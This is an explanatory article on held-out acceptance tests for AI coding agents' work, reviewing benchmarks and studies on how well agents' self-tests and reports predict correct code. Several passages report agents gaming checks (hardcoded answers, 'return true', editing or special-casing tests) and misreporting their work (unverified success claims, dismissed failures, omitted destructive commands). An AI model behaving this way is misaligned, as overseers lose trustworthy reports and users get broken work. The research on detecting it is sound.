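# Held-out acceptance tests for work that AI coding agents report as done

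## What is a held-out acceptance test, and what does it check?

A held-out acceptance test checks finished software using inputs and correct answers that the author could not see while writing the software. These tests have become more important with coding agents, systems in which a language model reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands until it reports that a task is done. Agents often write the tests as well as the code. In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) asks how to prove that a program works when agents wrote both the program and its tests, and says this feels like the most consequential question in software development right now. One answer is for whoever ordered the work to keep some test cases out of the agent's reach and run them on the delivered code.

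Suppose a firm asks an agent for a function that reads the amount on an invoice, so that "$12.50" becomes the number 12.5. The firm specifies that the function must handle amounts as they appear on its invoices, and points the agent to a folder of old ones. The agent writes the function, writes three tests for it ("$5.00", "$12.50" and "$0.99"), runs them and reports that the work is done and all tests pass. The report is true, but when a user loads the first real invoice, for "$1,250.00", the function stops with an error at the comma.

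### Four kinds of evidence

The firm had two pieces of evidence that the function worked, and both came from the agent. It could have had four kinds of evidence in all, which differ in how much the agent can influence them.

The agent's statement that the work is done is the least independent evidence, and it is only as reliable as the checking behind it. Self-tests, which the agent writes for its own work, add some evidence because anyone can rerun them and confirm that the code runs. But the agent chose the inputs and expected answers based on the same reading of the request that produced the code. If it didn't consider the comma when writing the function, it probably won't test for it. The agent may also be free to change the tests afterwards. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), an account of agent-only development at the security firm StrongDM, warns that an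 agent can lazily rewrite a test stored in the codebase to match the code.

Visible tests are written by someone other than the agent and given to it with the task, so they reflect a second person's reading of the request. If the firm's bookkeeper had supplied "$1,250.00" as a visible test, the agent would have seen the failure and presumably dealt with the comma. Visible tests help the agent get the work right, but they are less useful as proof that it is right, because the agent can work towards those particular cases. In the extreme case, it can add a line that returns 1250 whenever the text is exactly "$1,250.00", which makes the visible test pass while "$2,300.00" still fails.

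The agent doesn't see the inputs or expected results of held-out tests while it works, so it can't copy the answers or tailor its code to the tested cases. This makes held-out tests the most independent of the four, but not necessarily the most thorough. For example, the broken function would have passed a held-out test on "$7.25" but failed the bookkeeper's visible test.

### The basic terms

The specification states what the program must do. In the example, the specification is the firm's request and the invoices it refers to. A test runs the program on one input and compares the output with an expected result. The oracle is the part of the test that decides whether the output is right. It may be an equality check, a second program or a person looking at a screen. *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles* (2021) likewise divides test creation into selecting inputs and supplying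 oracles that judge the resulting execution.

A unit test exercises one small piece of code, often a single function, and may refer to internal parts by name. An acceptance test checks whether the delivered work meets the specification, through the interface that users or other programs will use. For the invoice function, that could mean loading an invoice the way the firm's staff do and looking at the amount that appears. Testers call a test black-box when it depends only on the code's inputs and outputs. A regression test checks that something that worked before a change still works after it.

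A test suite can give a false pass, accepting a program that violates the specification, as the agent's three tests did, or a false rejection, failing a program that satisfies it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a false rejection in a task on pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task description. Any correct solution that used another name failed before the tests checked its behaviour, which could not have happened with a black-box test.

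### The oracle problem

A computer can generate a million invoice amounts in moments, but testers also need a way to determine the correct output for each one, which is usually the harder half of testing. The standard reference is a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. It defines the problem as distinguishing, for a given input, the desired and correct behaviour from behaviour that may be incorrect, and describes it as a bottleneck for test automation as a whole. Researchers had by then spent nearly four decades on generating inputs automatically, but none of those advances helped testers work out what the output should be.

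The survey also defines the two kinds of error formally. Let *a* be a record of what a tester did to the program and how the program responded. Let G be the ground truth, an imagined oracle that always gives the right verdict on *a*, and let D be the oracle the tester actually has.

- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a): whatever D accepts really is correct.
- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a): whatever really is correct, D accepts.

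An unsound oracle accepts wrong outputs, and an incomplete one rejects right ones. Barr and colleagues note that an oracle cannot, in general, be both sound and complete. But both properties concern the verdict on a single record, so a suite with a faultless oracle can still give a false pass. The agent's suite did so because none of its inputs contained a comma, even though all three expected results were correct. A held-out suite therefore needs both correct expected results and inputs that reach the places where the program might be wrong, and hiding the suite provides neither.

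Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 into four groups according to how a test gets its right answers, known as its oracle. The largest group, with 317 publications, takes the oracle from a formal specification. Another 245 derive it from other sources, such as documentation, an earlier version of the program or a second version written by a different team. A further 76 rely on failures that are wrong in nearly any program, such as crashes. The last 56 cover cases with no automatic oracle, where a person must judge each output, and try to reduce that person's effort. Most commissioned software seems likely to need some of that human judgement, because few customers write formal specifications.

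People are also imperfect oracles. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an instructor describes oracles as heuristics that help people make decisions but sometimes point to the wrong one, so it matters who supplies them. In a self-test, the agent supplies the oracle, and if it misreads the request, the same mistake goes into both the code and the expected result. The remedy is to separate the tester from the developer, a need that Barr and colleagues credit Alan Turing with identifying first.

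### The parallel with machine learning, and its limit

In machine learning, researchers fit a model to one part of a dataset and test it on a "held-out" part that played no role in the fitting. A model that has only memorized its training examples does well on the first part and badly on the second. Hidden tests expose hardcoded answers for the same reason, a comparison McCarthy also makes.

An acceptance test score can't be interpreted in quite the same way as accuracy on a held-out dataset. In the textbook case, both parts of the dataset are random draws from one source, so accuracy on the held-out part estimates accuracy on further draws from that source, with a calculable margin of error. Testers rarely draw their cases at random from real use. They choose cases to represent requirements, typically one or a few per rule, and deliberately include rare inputs because the specification covers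 those too.

Say the firm holds out ten tests, one for each of ten rules about amounts, and the function scores 90% because it breaks only the rule about commas. If six in ten of the firm's invoices are for $1,000 or more, the function fails on 60% of real invoices. The same function might never fail at a newspaper kiosk. The 90% is the share of rules the function follows and doesn't measure how often users will run into trouble. Estimating a failure rate would require cases sampled from actual use, or weights that reflect it. For acceptance, it is more natural to treat each test as an obligation, so that one failure means the work does not meet the specification.

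### Three ways to hold tests out

The easiest method is to withhold a random share of an existing test suite. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) did this with programming problems that came with test cases, removing a random 30% of each problem's cases, up to ten, before the agent began. Because the hidden cases are of the same kinds as the visible ones, this method is the most similar to holding out test data in machine learning. It works well against hard-coded answers, but it can't make up for gaps in the original suite. If nobody wrote a case with a comma, the hidden tests won't include one.

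Another method is to write new tests that combine features the visible tests check one at a time. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), the visible tests for a database program join tables, group rows and filter groups separately, and the hidden tests do all three in a single query. The hidden tests add no new requirements, because the specification already requires the features to work together. In the invoice example, visible tests might cover a comma in one case and a minus sign in another, and the hidden test would use "-$1,250.00". Writing these tests takes more work than splitting tests at random, and the writer has to make sure each combination follows from the specification.

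The third method uses the public record that open-source projects keep of their problems and repairs. A repair often comes with tests. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned such records into a benchmark. They collected pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 12 Python projects on GitHub and kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files. They split each pull request into its tests and its solution. They then added the tests to the old code and ran them, added the solution and ran them again, and compared the two logs.

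A fail-to-pass test fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code, which is evidence that the issue is fixed. A pass-to-pass test passes on both and is a regression test, used to show that the repair broke nothing else. Jimenez and colleagues narrowed 93,139 pull requests to 11,407 candidates, then kept 2,294 as tasks after discarding those that would not install or run or had no fail-to-pass test. An agent receives the text of the issue and the old code, but never the tests. Its change counts as a solution only if every test of both kinds passes, and a missing test counts as a failure.

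The typical task has 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test. 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, so the verdict on whether the issue is fixed depends on a single hidden test. That is weak evidence about an individual task, even if the average over thousands of tasks is informative.

Tests from a real change are useful because the need was real and at least one program is known to pass them. Their weakness is that a developer wrote them to fit one particular solution. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, in which a user reports that the library ignores a certain option. To pass the hidden test, the code must give a warning whose wording the developers settled in a discussion that the agent cannot read. In another benchmark task, OpenAI found hidden tests that required two leading spaces where the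 example in the prompt had one. Jimenez and colleagues tried to screen out tests that depend on arbitrary names, but the pylint task described earlier got through.

Tests from a public repository may not be hidden at all. By February 2026 OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, its hand-checked subset of 500 tasks, partly because every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. The method has still spread. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists later versions for Java and other languages, for issues that involve images, and for whole new features.

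### Use outside benchmarks

StrongDM is the best-known example of a firm that says it relies on hidden tests to decide whether to accept a piece of work, rather than to measure agents as a benchmark does. Its three-person AI team, which started in July 2025, made it a rule that humans neither write nor review the code, so the team depends almost entirely on testing to check the work. According to McCarthy, a co-founder of the team, the agents soon began taking shortcuts such as `return true`, which answers yes to any input and so passes a narrowly written test.

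In response, the team wrote what it calls scenarios. A scenario is a story of a user doing something from beginning to end, often stored outside the codebase. The software that Willison saw manages user permissions across connected services, so the team had agents build working imitations of six of those services, including Slack and Jira. The team says it can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these imitations. A language model judges the outcome, and the team reports "satisfaction", the fraction of observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. This score applies to real customers only to the extent that the scenarios resemble what those customers do.

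Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* criticizes the use of a model as judge. It argues that a builder and an inspector based on the same technology may share blind spots, and that no variety of tests fully removes the risk of both missing the same thing. In the terms used above, the inputs are independent of the agent, but the oracle is only partly so. The argument seems right to us in principle, but it is hard to say how much shared blind spots matter in practice, because McCarthy's account gives no defect counts.

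StrongDM's agents also get the results of the scenarios. StrongDM's *Core Philosophy* describes a loop that runs until the holdout scenarios pass and stay passing. Willison, who visited the StrongDM team in October 2025, likened the scenarios to aggressive testing by an external quality-assurance team. The comparison fits the loop too, since such a team keeps its test plans private and sends the developers a list of what failed. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark, is stricter and withholds both the tests and the results from the agents.

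## How well do an agent's report and its own passing tests predict correct work?

FeatureArc directly measures how well an agent's own tests predict correct work. Wang and colleagues let the agents test their own work but withheld the hidden tests and their results. The results of each agent's last test run were almost unrelated to the same code's results on the hidden tests.

The benchmark has 73 tasks from the histories of 53 open-source projects in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go. Each task follows one feature through two to ten stages, 263 in all, and every stage extends the one before. For each stage, the agent receives a description of the required behaviour, with acceptance criteria, and a list of the names, signatures and error messages that the code must provide. It works in one continuous session on its own earlier code and decides when each stage is finished. Hidden tests then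 check both the new behaviour (fail-to-pass) and the old (pass-to-pass). The next stage starts from the agent's code even if that code fails the tests.

Ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, attempted every task. They passed the first stage in 62.7% of attempts, but their final code passed the tests for the whole feature in 28.5%. For Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten, the rates were 83.6% and 49.3%.

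The agent's own tests were passing at the end of 73.8% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests of new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages and 45.2% of stages that ended with the agent's own tests failing.

### What "tests pass" is worth

These percentages are easier to use as counts. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, so some may be off by one or two.

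| Agent's last self-test | Stages | Passed hidden tests | Failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 1,941 | 1,023 | 918 |
| Failed | 367 | 166 | 201 |
| None run, or unclear | 322 | 137 | 185 |
| All stages | 2,630 | 1,326 | 1,304 |

Call a stage correct if it passed the hidden tests of new behaviour. A passing self-test then occurred in 1,023 of the 1,326 correct stages, about 77%, and in 918 of the 1,304 incorrect ones, about 70%. The ratio of these two rates is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often a sign appears when a claim is true than when it is false:

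P(self-test passes | correct) ÷ P(self-test passes | incorrect) = 0.771 ÷ 0.704 ≈ 1.1

Multiplying the odds that the work is correct before seeing the sign by the ratio gives the odds after seeing it. In FeatureArc, the odds start at 1,326 to 1,304, or about 1.02 to 1. After a passing self-test, they are about 1.11 to 1, which is the 52.7% above. If a user had good reason to expect correct work 80% of the time, and the same ratio held, "all tests pass" should raise that estimate to about 81%. A sign with a ratio of 10 would raise an estimate of 50% to 91%.

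The ratio is so low because the message accompanies bad work almost as often as good work. Agents tend to stop once their own tests pass, so most of the remaining errors are ones those tests cannot detect, and a user learns very little from the final pass. Running the tests may still have helped the agent remove many mistakes before the stage ended, but FeatureArc has no comparison group of agents working without tests that would show this.

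The ratio of 1.1 pools ten agents and all the tasks, so it may not hold for any particular agent. For Claude Opus 5.5 the ratio is about 1.01, since its stages passed the hidden tests 68.6% of the time after a passing self-test and 68.1% after a failing one. GPT-6 Astra had a wider gap, 54.5% against 46.4%, while Kimi K3 did slightly better after a failing self-test than after a passing one. Pooling could also exaggerate how well self-tests predict correct work if difficult stages make agents fail both their own tests and the hidden ones. To account for this, Wang and colleagues compared agents that worked on the same stage but got different self-test results. The average hidden-test pass rates were 52.9% after a passing self-test and 47.9% after a failing one, a gap of 5 points compared with 7.5 in the pooled data.

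The labels for how each stage's last test run ended also contain some error. Three language models assigned them, and one author, who labelled a sample without seeing the models' answers, agreed with them 91.1% of the time. Mislabelling on that scale would push the ratio a little towards 1, but it could hardly hide a strong signal.

The state of the code before a stage began predicted the hidden-test result much better than a passing self-test did. Among stages that followed a failed one, 713 ended on a passing self-test, and 24.5% of those passed the hidden tests. Among stages that followed a passed one and ended on a passing self-test, 71.3% passed the hidden tests. The rates for all stages, whatever the self-test result, were 22.6% after a failure and 70.2% after a pass, so a passing self-test added only one or two percentage points.

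A user with no outside check can't tell which of the two situations applies, and the agents usually couldn't either. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error, yet 72.9% of failed later stages involved a defect left over from an earlier stage. Agents fixed the earlier error in 34 of the 50 stages where they noticed one.

### Failing self-tests and fuller self-tests

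Agents attributed the failure to something unrelated or pre-existing in 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test. They had run the same test on the stage's starting code, to see whether it already failed there, in only 23 of those 321 stages.

Many of these explanations may have been right. Of the 367 stages, 166 passed the hidden tests of new behaviour, and these must include at least 120 of the 321 stages with a dismissed failure. But without the run on the starting code, neither the agent nor the user could tell which explanations were right. The check usually takes little effort, and a user who reads "one unrelated test still fails" can reasonably ask for it.

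What the agent's tests covered predicted correct work better than whether they passed. The agent's checks exercised every acceptance criterion in 68.4% of stages. Of those stages, 54.9% passed the hidden tests, compared with 42.1% of stages where the checks exercised only some criteria. Among agents working on the same stage, the average pass rates were 50.4% and 38.5%. That gap of about 12 points is more than twice the gap between passing and failing self-tests, so a reviewer with only a few minutes would do better to read what an agent's tests cover than to confirm that they pass.

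Even so, 45% of the stages with complete coverage failed. In 62% of those failures, the agent was building on an earlier stage whose failure it had not noticed. In another 239 failures, the agent started from sound code, exercised every criterion and saw its tests pass. The next section discusses why such tests miss requirements.

To check whether the hidden tests went beyond what the agent had been asked to do, FeatureArc's first author reviewed a random sample of 60 such stages, looking at the first expectation that the code failed to meet in each. A current or earlier specification stated 34 of these expectations explicitly, and another 12 followed from the specifications. The remaining 14, under a quarter of the sample, followed only from the starting repository, so the agent had to infer them from existing code. It is less clear that an agent should fail a stage over one of those.

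In 236 of the 1,304 failed stages (18.1%), the hidden suite did not compile against the agent's code, and Wang and colleagues hold the agent responsible for 228 of them. The usual cause was an interface mismatch, such as a missing name or a wrong parameter type. About three quarters of the missing names appeared in the current specification or an earlier one, so most of these stages did break a stated requirement. But because the hidden tests never ran, these failures don't show whether the code behaved correctly in other respects, and the agent's own tests may have been accurate about that. Even if all 236 stages had ended on a passing self-test, excluding them would raise the likelihood ratio only to about 1.2, so a passing self-test would still be a poor predictor of correct work.

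### A benchmark where most work is correct

About half the stages in FeatureArc fail, and self-tests might predict correctness better on work that agents usually get right. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) studies such work. It turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each and gave them to ten models: four Claude models, three GPT models, two GLM models and Kimi K3. Each request started a new conversation, and the agent worked on the code left from the previous request. Hidden tests graded every submission, and the agent never learned the result.

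The models completed 95% of requests on average when given one at a time, but only 51% of the chains of requests. Cuadron and Gupta found that the models did about as well building on verified code they had written themselves as on verified code written by a human. The models did much worse when they built on code containing mistakes that nobody had caught.

The agents had run tests before 97% of the 55,487 submissions that Cuadron and Gupta counted. Of the submissions that missed the request, 59% followed a clean local run, in which every test passed. Based on the study's other figures, roughly 61% of all submissions followed a clean run, so clean runs were about as common before misses as before other submissions. Submissions that followed a clean run failed 8.3% of the time, against 8.6% for all submissions, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.04. A user who trusted only submissions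 with passing tests would have been right more than 90% of the time, almost exactly as often as a user who trusted every submission.

Here too, the hidden tests may have caused some of the failures. A model acting as judge attributed 795 of 4,787 failed requests to a hidden test that was stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. The attribution is rough, since two such judges chose the same cause only 55% of the time in an earlier check. Even if a clean run had preceded all 795, excluding them would again raise the ratio only to about 1.2.

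Cuadron and Gupta also examined a sample of 300 missed and 300 accepted requests from earlier runs of five models. The last test run had passed in 78% of the misses and 73% of the accepted requests, a difference that could be due to chance. In 184 of the misses, the last run had passed and the agent had claimed success. In half of those, the passing run was the repository's own suite rather than a script or a few selected tests. A long-standing suite mostly checks old behaviour, so it can easily pass when a new request is unmet.

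In at least 43 of the 300 misses (14.3%), a test that failed in grading had already appeared in the agent's output before it submitted the work, and the last mention of that test showed a failure. Presumably these were mostly existing tests that the agent could run. The true share may be higher, because agents often print only a summary of test results.

A second agent's opinion was not much better evidence than the first agent's tests. Each of the ten models reviewed 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong. On average, the models judged 53% correctly. Seven models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three were stricter but also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

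By contrast, even a minimal message based on the hidden tests helped. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and allowed one repair, which raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. But with the repairs, the share of chains in which the agent broke a working test also rose, by 3 to 9 points.

### Honest errors, unverified claims and knowingly false reports

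A hidden test can show that work reported as done is wrong, but not how the report came to be wrong. This can happen in at least three ways, which call for different remedies. The invoice function from the previous section illustrates them.

- In an honest error, the agent checks its work, the checks pass, and the work is wrong anyway. The agent's failure to consider the comma was an error of this kind.
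- In an unverified claim, the agent states something it has not checked. It might report that the firm's old invoices all load without having loaded any. The claim may even be true.
- In a knowingly false report, the agent has seen evidence that the work is wrong and conceals it. It might watch "$1,250.00" fail and then report that every amount works.

Rerunning the agent's tests won't reveal an honest error, because they will pass again. Catching one takes a test written by someone who read the request differently. An unverified claim is easier to detect, since the log shows whether the agent ran the check. A knowingly false report is the hardest to establish, because the log can show that a failure appeared in the agent's output but not whether the model took it into account. The 43 misses above could equally be concealment, oversight or a mistaken belief that the failure was unrelated.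 The dismissals in FeatureArc are mostly unverified claims, since in nearly all of them the agent had not run the test on the starting code.

Three small studies suggest that knowingly false reports are uncommon, at least in the settings they cover. The studies define a false claim differently, so their rates cannot be compared.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) has the loosest definition. An "over-claim" is a final message that claims completion while fewer than half of the hidden tests pass. The definition doesn't depend on what the agent had seen, so it includes honest errors, and it excludes any completion claim for work that passes, say, 60% of the tests. Dhuri gave four coding agents small web applications to extend. In some runs the repository contained a rules file, a page of standing instructions for agents. Of 209 completion claims in the main experiment, 11 were over-claims,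 all from OpenAI's Codex CLI in runs with the rules file.

Those 11 cases look like honest errors. One rule required certain requests to carry an idempotency key, an identifier that stops a repeated request from taking effect twice. Codex CLI applied the rule to parts of the program where the task had not asked for it. Its own tests passed, and it accurately reported that they had. The hidden tests never sent the key, so they failed. Dhuri considers the agent's reading defensible from the text of the rules and draws no conclusion about intent. The cases come from four repositories in which later steps inherited the first error, so they represent fewer than 11 independent mistakes.

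In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) used a definition of a false claim that is closer to deception. Each test repository offered a proper solution and a shortcut that only looked finished, and an agent made a false claim if it took the shortcut and reported the job as done. Most of the 14 combinations of model and software never did this in 12 runs, and Codex and Gemini CLI did it twice.

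Parikh separately compared final messages with the agents' command logs and counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, didn't mention a destructive command it had run, or edited files and then reported almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these things in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, while most combinations never did. The count mixes unsupported claims with omissions, so it doesn't measure how often agents lie. Three runs per scenario are also too few to rank the products.

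The pilot for *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) used the strictest definition of a false "done". The agent must have seen tests fail or edited the tests, and its report must have hidden this. Ghosh gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, programs whose tests contradicted each other, so no honest solution could pass them all. The model reported that the work was not done in 23 of 36 runs. In the other 13 it reported success but disclosed the problem, and it never hid a failure.

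Zero out of 36 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%, and a 4-billion-parameter model on toy tasks is weak evidence about the much larger models that firms use. The pilot is more useful as a warning against judging a model's claims by its actions alone. In nine runs the model edited the contradictory test and then declared the work done. Those runs would count as nine false claims if only the actions were checked, but all nine reports openly described the edit.

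Ghosh then tested three larger Claude models on programming problems with a deliberately wrong test. In 55 runs, a model passed by adding a special case for that test to its code. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the model disclosed the special case in all 55. Without being asked, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it in none of their 52 runs, mostly because they wrote no visible text. A second model that read only the requested reports identified all 55 special cases and flagged 5 of 202 honest runs.

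A report can therefore be good evidence of what an agent did, if someone asks for one. It is much weaker evidence that the work is right, because an agent can't report a mistake it hasn't noticed.

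## Why do tests an agent writes for itself miss requirements?

An agent can start from sound code, test every acceptance criterion and still miss a fault, as happened in 239 of FeatureArc's failed stages.

A self-test compares the code with what the agent believes the code should do. If the agent means to subtract and types a plus sign, the two disagree, the test fails and the agent fixes the slip. If the belief itself is wrong or incomplete, the code and the belief agree and the test passes. This can happen in at least five ways, which a one-line version of the invoice function illustrates. It now returns the amount in whole cents:

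```python
def cents(text):
    return int(float(text.strip("$()")) * 100)
```

The function removes dollar signs and brackets from the ends of the text, converts the rest to a number, multiplies it by 100 and drops any decimals. Suppose the specification says that an amount in brackets is a credit and should be negative. The function returns a positive number instead, and it still stops with an error if the amount contains a comma. It also returns 1998 for "$19.99", because the computer stores 19.99 as a slightly smaller number and the function drops the decimals instead of rounding to the nearest cent. Yet it passes all the tests in the first four examples below.

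The agent may misread the request and carry the misreading into both the code and the test. Here it takes the brackets for decoration:

```python
assert cents("($40.00)") == 4000
# The specification requires -4000.
```

It may copy the expected value from the code's own output. It runs the function, sees 1998 and writes that down as the answer:

```python
assert cents("$19.99") == 1998
# The right answer is 1999.
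```

The test may check too little. It might print the result for someone to read, or confirm only that there is a result:

```python
print(cents("$19.99"))
assert cents("$19.99") is not None
```

The inputs may be the easy ones that the agent had in mind when it wrote the code:

```python
assert cents("$5.00") == 500
assert cents("$12.50") == 1250
```

Both expected values are right, but neither amount has a comma or brackets, and a computer can store 5 and 12.5 exactly. Other easy inputs are harder to spot. A function that should reverse a piece of text will pass a test on "level" even if it returns the text unchanged.

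Finally, the agent may stop at the first pass. Suppose it does try "$1,250.00", sees the error and changes the function to remove commas:

```python
    return int(float(text.replace(",", "").strip("$()")) * 100)
assert cents("$1,250.00") == 125000
```

The test now passes, and the agent reports that it is done. Nothing prompts it to try "-$40.00", which still makes the function fail with an error.

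### Why line coverage doesn't reveal the problem

Developers often judge how thorough a test suite is by its line coverage, the percentage of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests. The body of `cents` is a single line, so every test above reaches 100% coverage.

Longer programs have the same problem, because the lines that run depend only on the code and the inputs. Changing 4000 to -4000 in the first test, or keeping the call to `cents` and dropping the comparison, would leave the coverage unchanged. Coverage therefore can't detect a shared misreading, a copied answer or a weak check, since all three affect only how the test checks the output. It can sometimes show that the inputs are too easy, for example when the code has a separate branch for commas and no test reaches it. But if the agent forgot about commas entirely, the code has no such branch, so coverage can't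 show that the tests lack an input with a comma.

Mutation testing is a stricter measure. A tool plants small faults in the code, one at a time, and counts how many make at least one test fail. This exposes weak checks such as `is not None`, which passes whatever number the code returns. It doesn't expose wrong expected values, because a test that expects 1998 catches planted faults about as well as one that expects 1999. *TDD inside the agent loop*, an article on software author Martin Fowler's website, describes an example in which an agent's tests covered 99% of its code and caught 77% of the planted faults. According to the model that reviewed the work, the program also added employee counts to a dollar total, and one test required that wrong total.

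### Would a second author make the same mistake?

How well a separate tester guards against misreadings depends on how often two authors make the same mistake. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, far more than would be expected if failures were independent. Some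 parts of the problem were harder than others, and people who worked separately made mistakes in the same parts.

Language models may be even less independent than students, because they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the agreement is due to chance, and the figure may not carry over to programming. Still, the results suggest that a second model will catch only some of the first one's misreadings.

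### Tests that follow the code instead of the specification

A test author who has seen the code may also trust it too much. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents write checks that match the specification when they can also see a program.

The benchmark has 291 tasks from 13 Python projects. In each task, the agent receives one requirement, the project's code and a program that implements the feature. The agent isn't told whether that program is correct and is instructed to treat the requirement as the standard. It then writes test inputs and checks, and the checks must work on all valid inputs, including ones the agent didn't choose.

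One requirement in astropy, an astronomy library, is that a function must raise a certain error for any value that is not a string, a Cosmology object or `None`, Python's empty value. A good check passes the number 2.5 to the function and confirms that it raises the error. The check accepts any result for a string, because this requirement doesn't define how the function should handle strings.

To score the checks, Zhong and colleagues ran them on three kinds of program.

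- The gold implementation is the project's own code, which satisfies the requirement.
- The violating implementation breaks that one requirement. In the astropy task, it lets numbers through without an error.
- The valid alternatives satisfy the requirement but differ from the gold implementation in other respects.

Checks count as faithful if they reject the implementation that violates the requirement and accept both the gold implementation and all the correct alternatives. If a benchmark has only one correct program, it can't distinguish a check of the requirement from a check that the code behaves exactly like that program. For example, if the requirement is about commas and the check also tests the exact wording of an error message, the gold implementation will pass, but an equally good program with different wording will fail.

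The alternatives came from the same process as the violations. Claude Opus 5 split the specifications of 30 features into single requirements and, for each requirement, wrote a program that broke it. Each program had to pass the project's original tests and behave differently from the gold implementation on some input. GPT-5.6-sol then had to confirm, in at least two of three votes, that the program broke the intended requirement and no other. Each program could serve as both a violation and an alternative, because one that breaks only the rule about brackets is still a valid alternative for judging a test about commas. Two of the authors reviewed 50 tasks by hand and agreed with 98% of the pipeline's decisions.

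| Agent | Rejected the violating program | Rejected a valid program | Faithful checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6-sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |

GPT-5.6-sol caught clearly more faults than GLM-5.3 but also rejected more valid programs, so the two wrote faithful checks about equally often. Detection rates would probably be higher for ordinary faults, because every violating program here had already passed the project's own tests. The rates of faithful checks are upper limits, because a check may make unjustified demands that none of the available valid programs exposes.

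False alarms accounted for 42% to 60% of each agent's failures. To find out why agents missed violations, Zhong and colleagues replaced the agents' inputs, where they could, with inputs known to expose the fault, but kept the agents' checks. The tests then caught about two thirds of the violations GPT-5.6-sol had missed and half of those GLM-5.3 had missed. Roughly three quarters of the other two agents' misses remained, so better inputs would not have been enough for them.

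A task from seaborn, a charting library, shows that a check can be too weak even when it uses the right input. The edges of a histogram's bars must fall halfway between whole numbers. One program violates this requirement by moving every edge except the two outermost by 0.1. It still passes a check on the number of bars or on the range they cover.

Stopping too early explains less of the problem. Zhong and colleagues tested limits of 30, 50 and 80 model calls on a subset of 100 tasks. The limit hardly changed GPT-5.6-sol's results or the share of Claude Opus 5's checks that were faithful. The other two agents wrote more faithful checks with 80 calls than with 50.

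On the same 100 tasks, Zhong and colleagues then showed the agents the violating program instead of the gold one. Each cell in the table below gives the figure for agents that saw the gold program, followed by the figure for agents that saw the violating one.

| Agent | Faithful checks | Rejected the violating program | Rejected the gold program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6-sol | 65% → 46% | 83% → 78% | 4% → 29% |
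| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 52% → 21% | 66% → 33% | 4% → 31% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% → 28% | 70% → 67% | 15% → 41% |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 68% → 39% | 75% → 44% | 0% → 12% |

The share of faithful checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. When their own checks rejected the program they had been shown, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 nearly always concluded that the checks were wrong, and their final checks often accepted the faulty program. GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly blamed the program and caught almost as many violations as before. But their checks also enforced requirements that were not in the specification, and so rejected the gold program much more often.

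An agent testing its own work also has a possibly faulty program in front of it, and it wrote that program itself. Whoever writes an acceptance test should therefore work from the specification without seeing the code. SpecGuardBench supports this only indirectly, because it didn't test any agents without showing them a program. The specification also has to state the names and formats needed to call the code, since the test author can't look them up in the code.

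### Tests that print results instead of checking them

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents put in their tests when they aren't required to write any. It analyses recorded runs of six models from late 2025 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The agents' instructions recommended testing edge cases but left the details to the model.

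How often a model wrote new test files was only weakly related to how many tasks it solved. GPT-5.2 wrote them in 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while MiniMax M2 wrote them in 98.6% and solved 61.0%. Among runs with new test files, agents ran those files an average of 6.5 times on tasks they failed to solve and 4.8 times on tasks they solved, presumably because they were struggling with the failed tasks.

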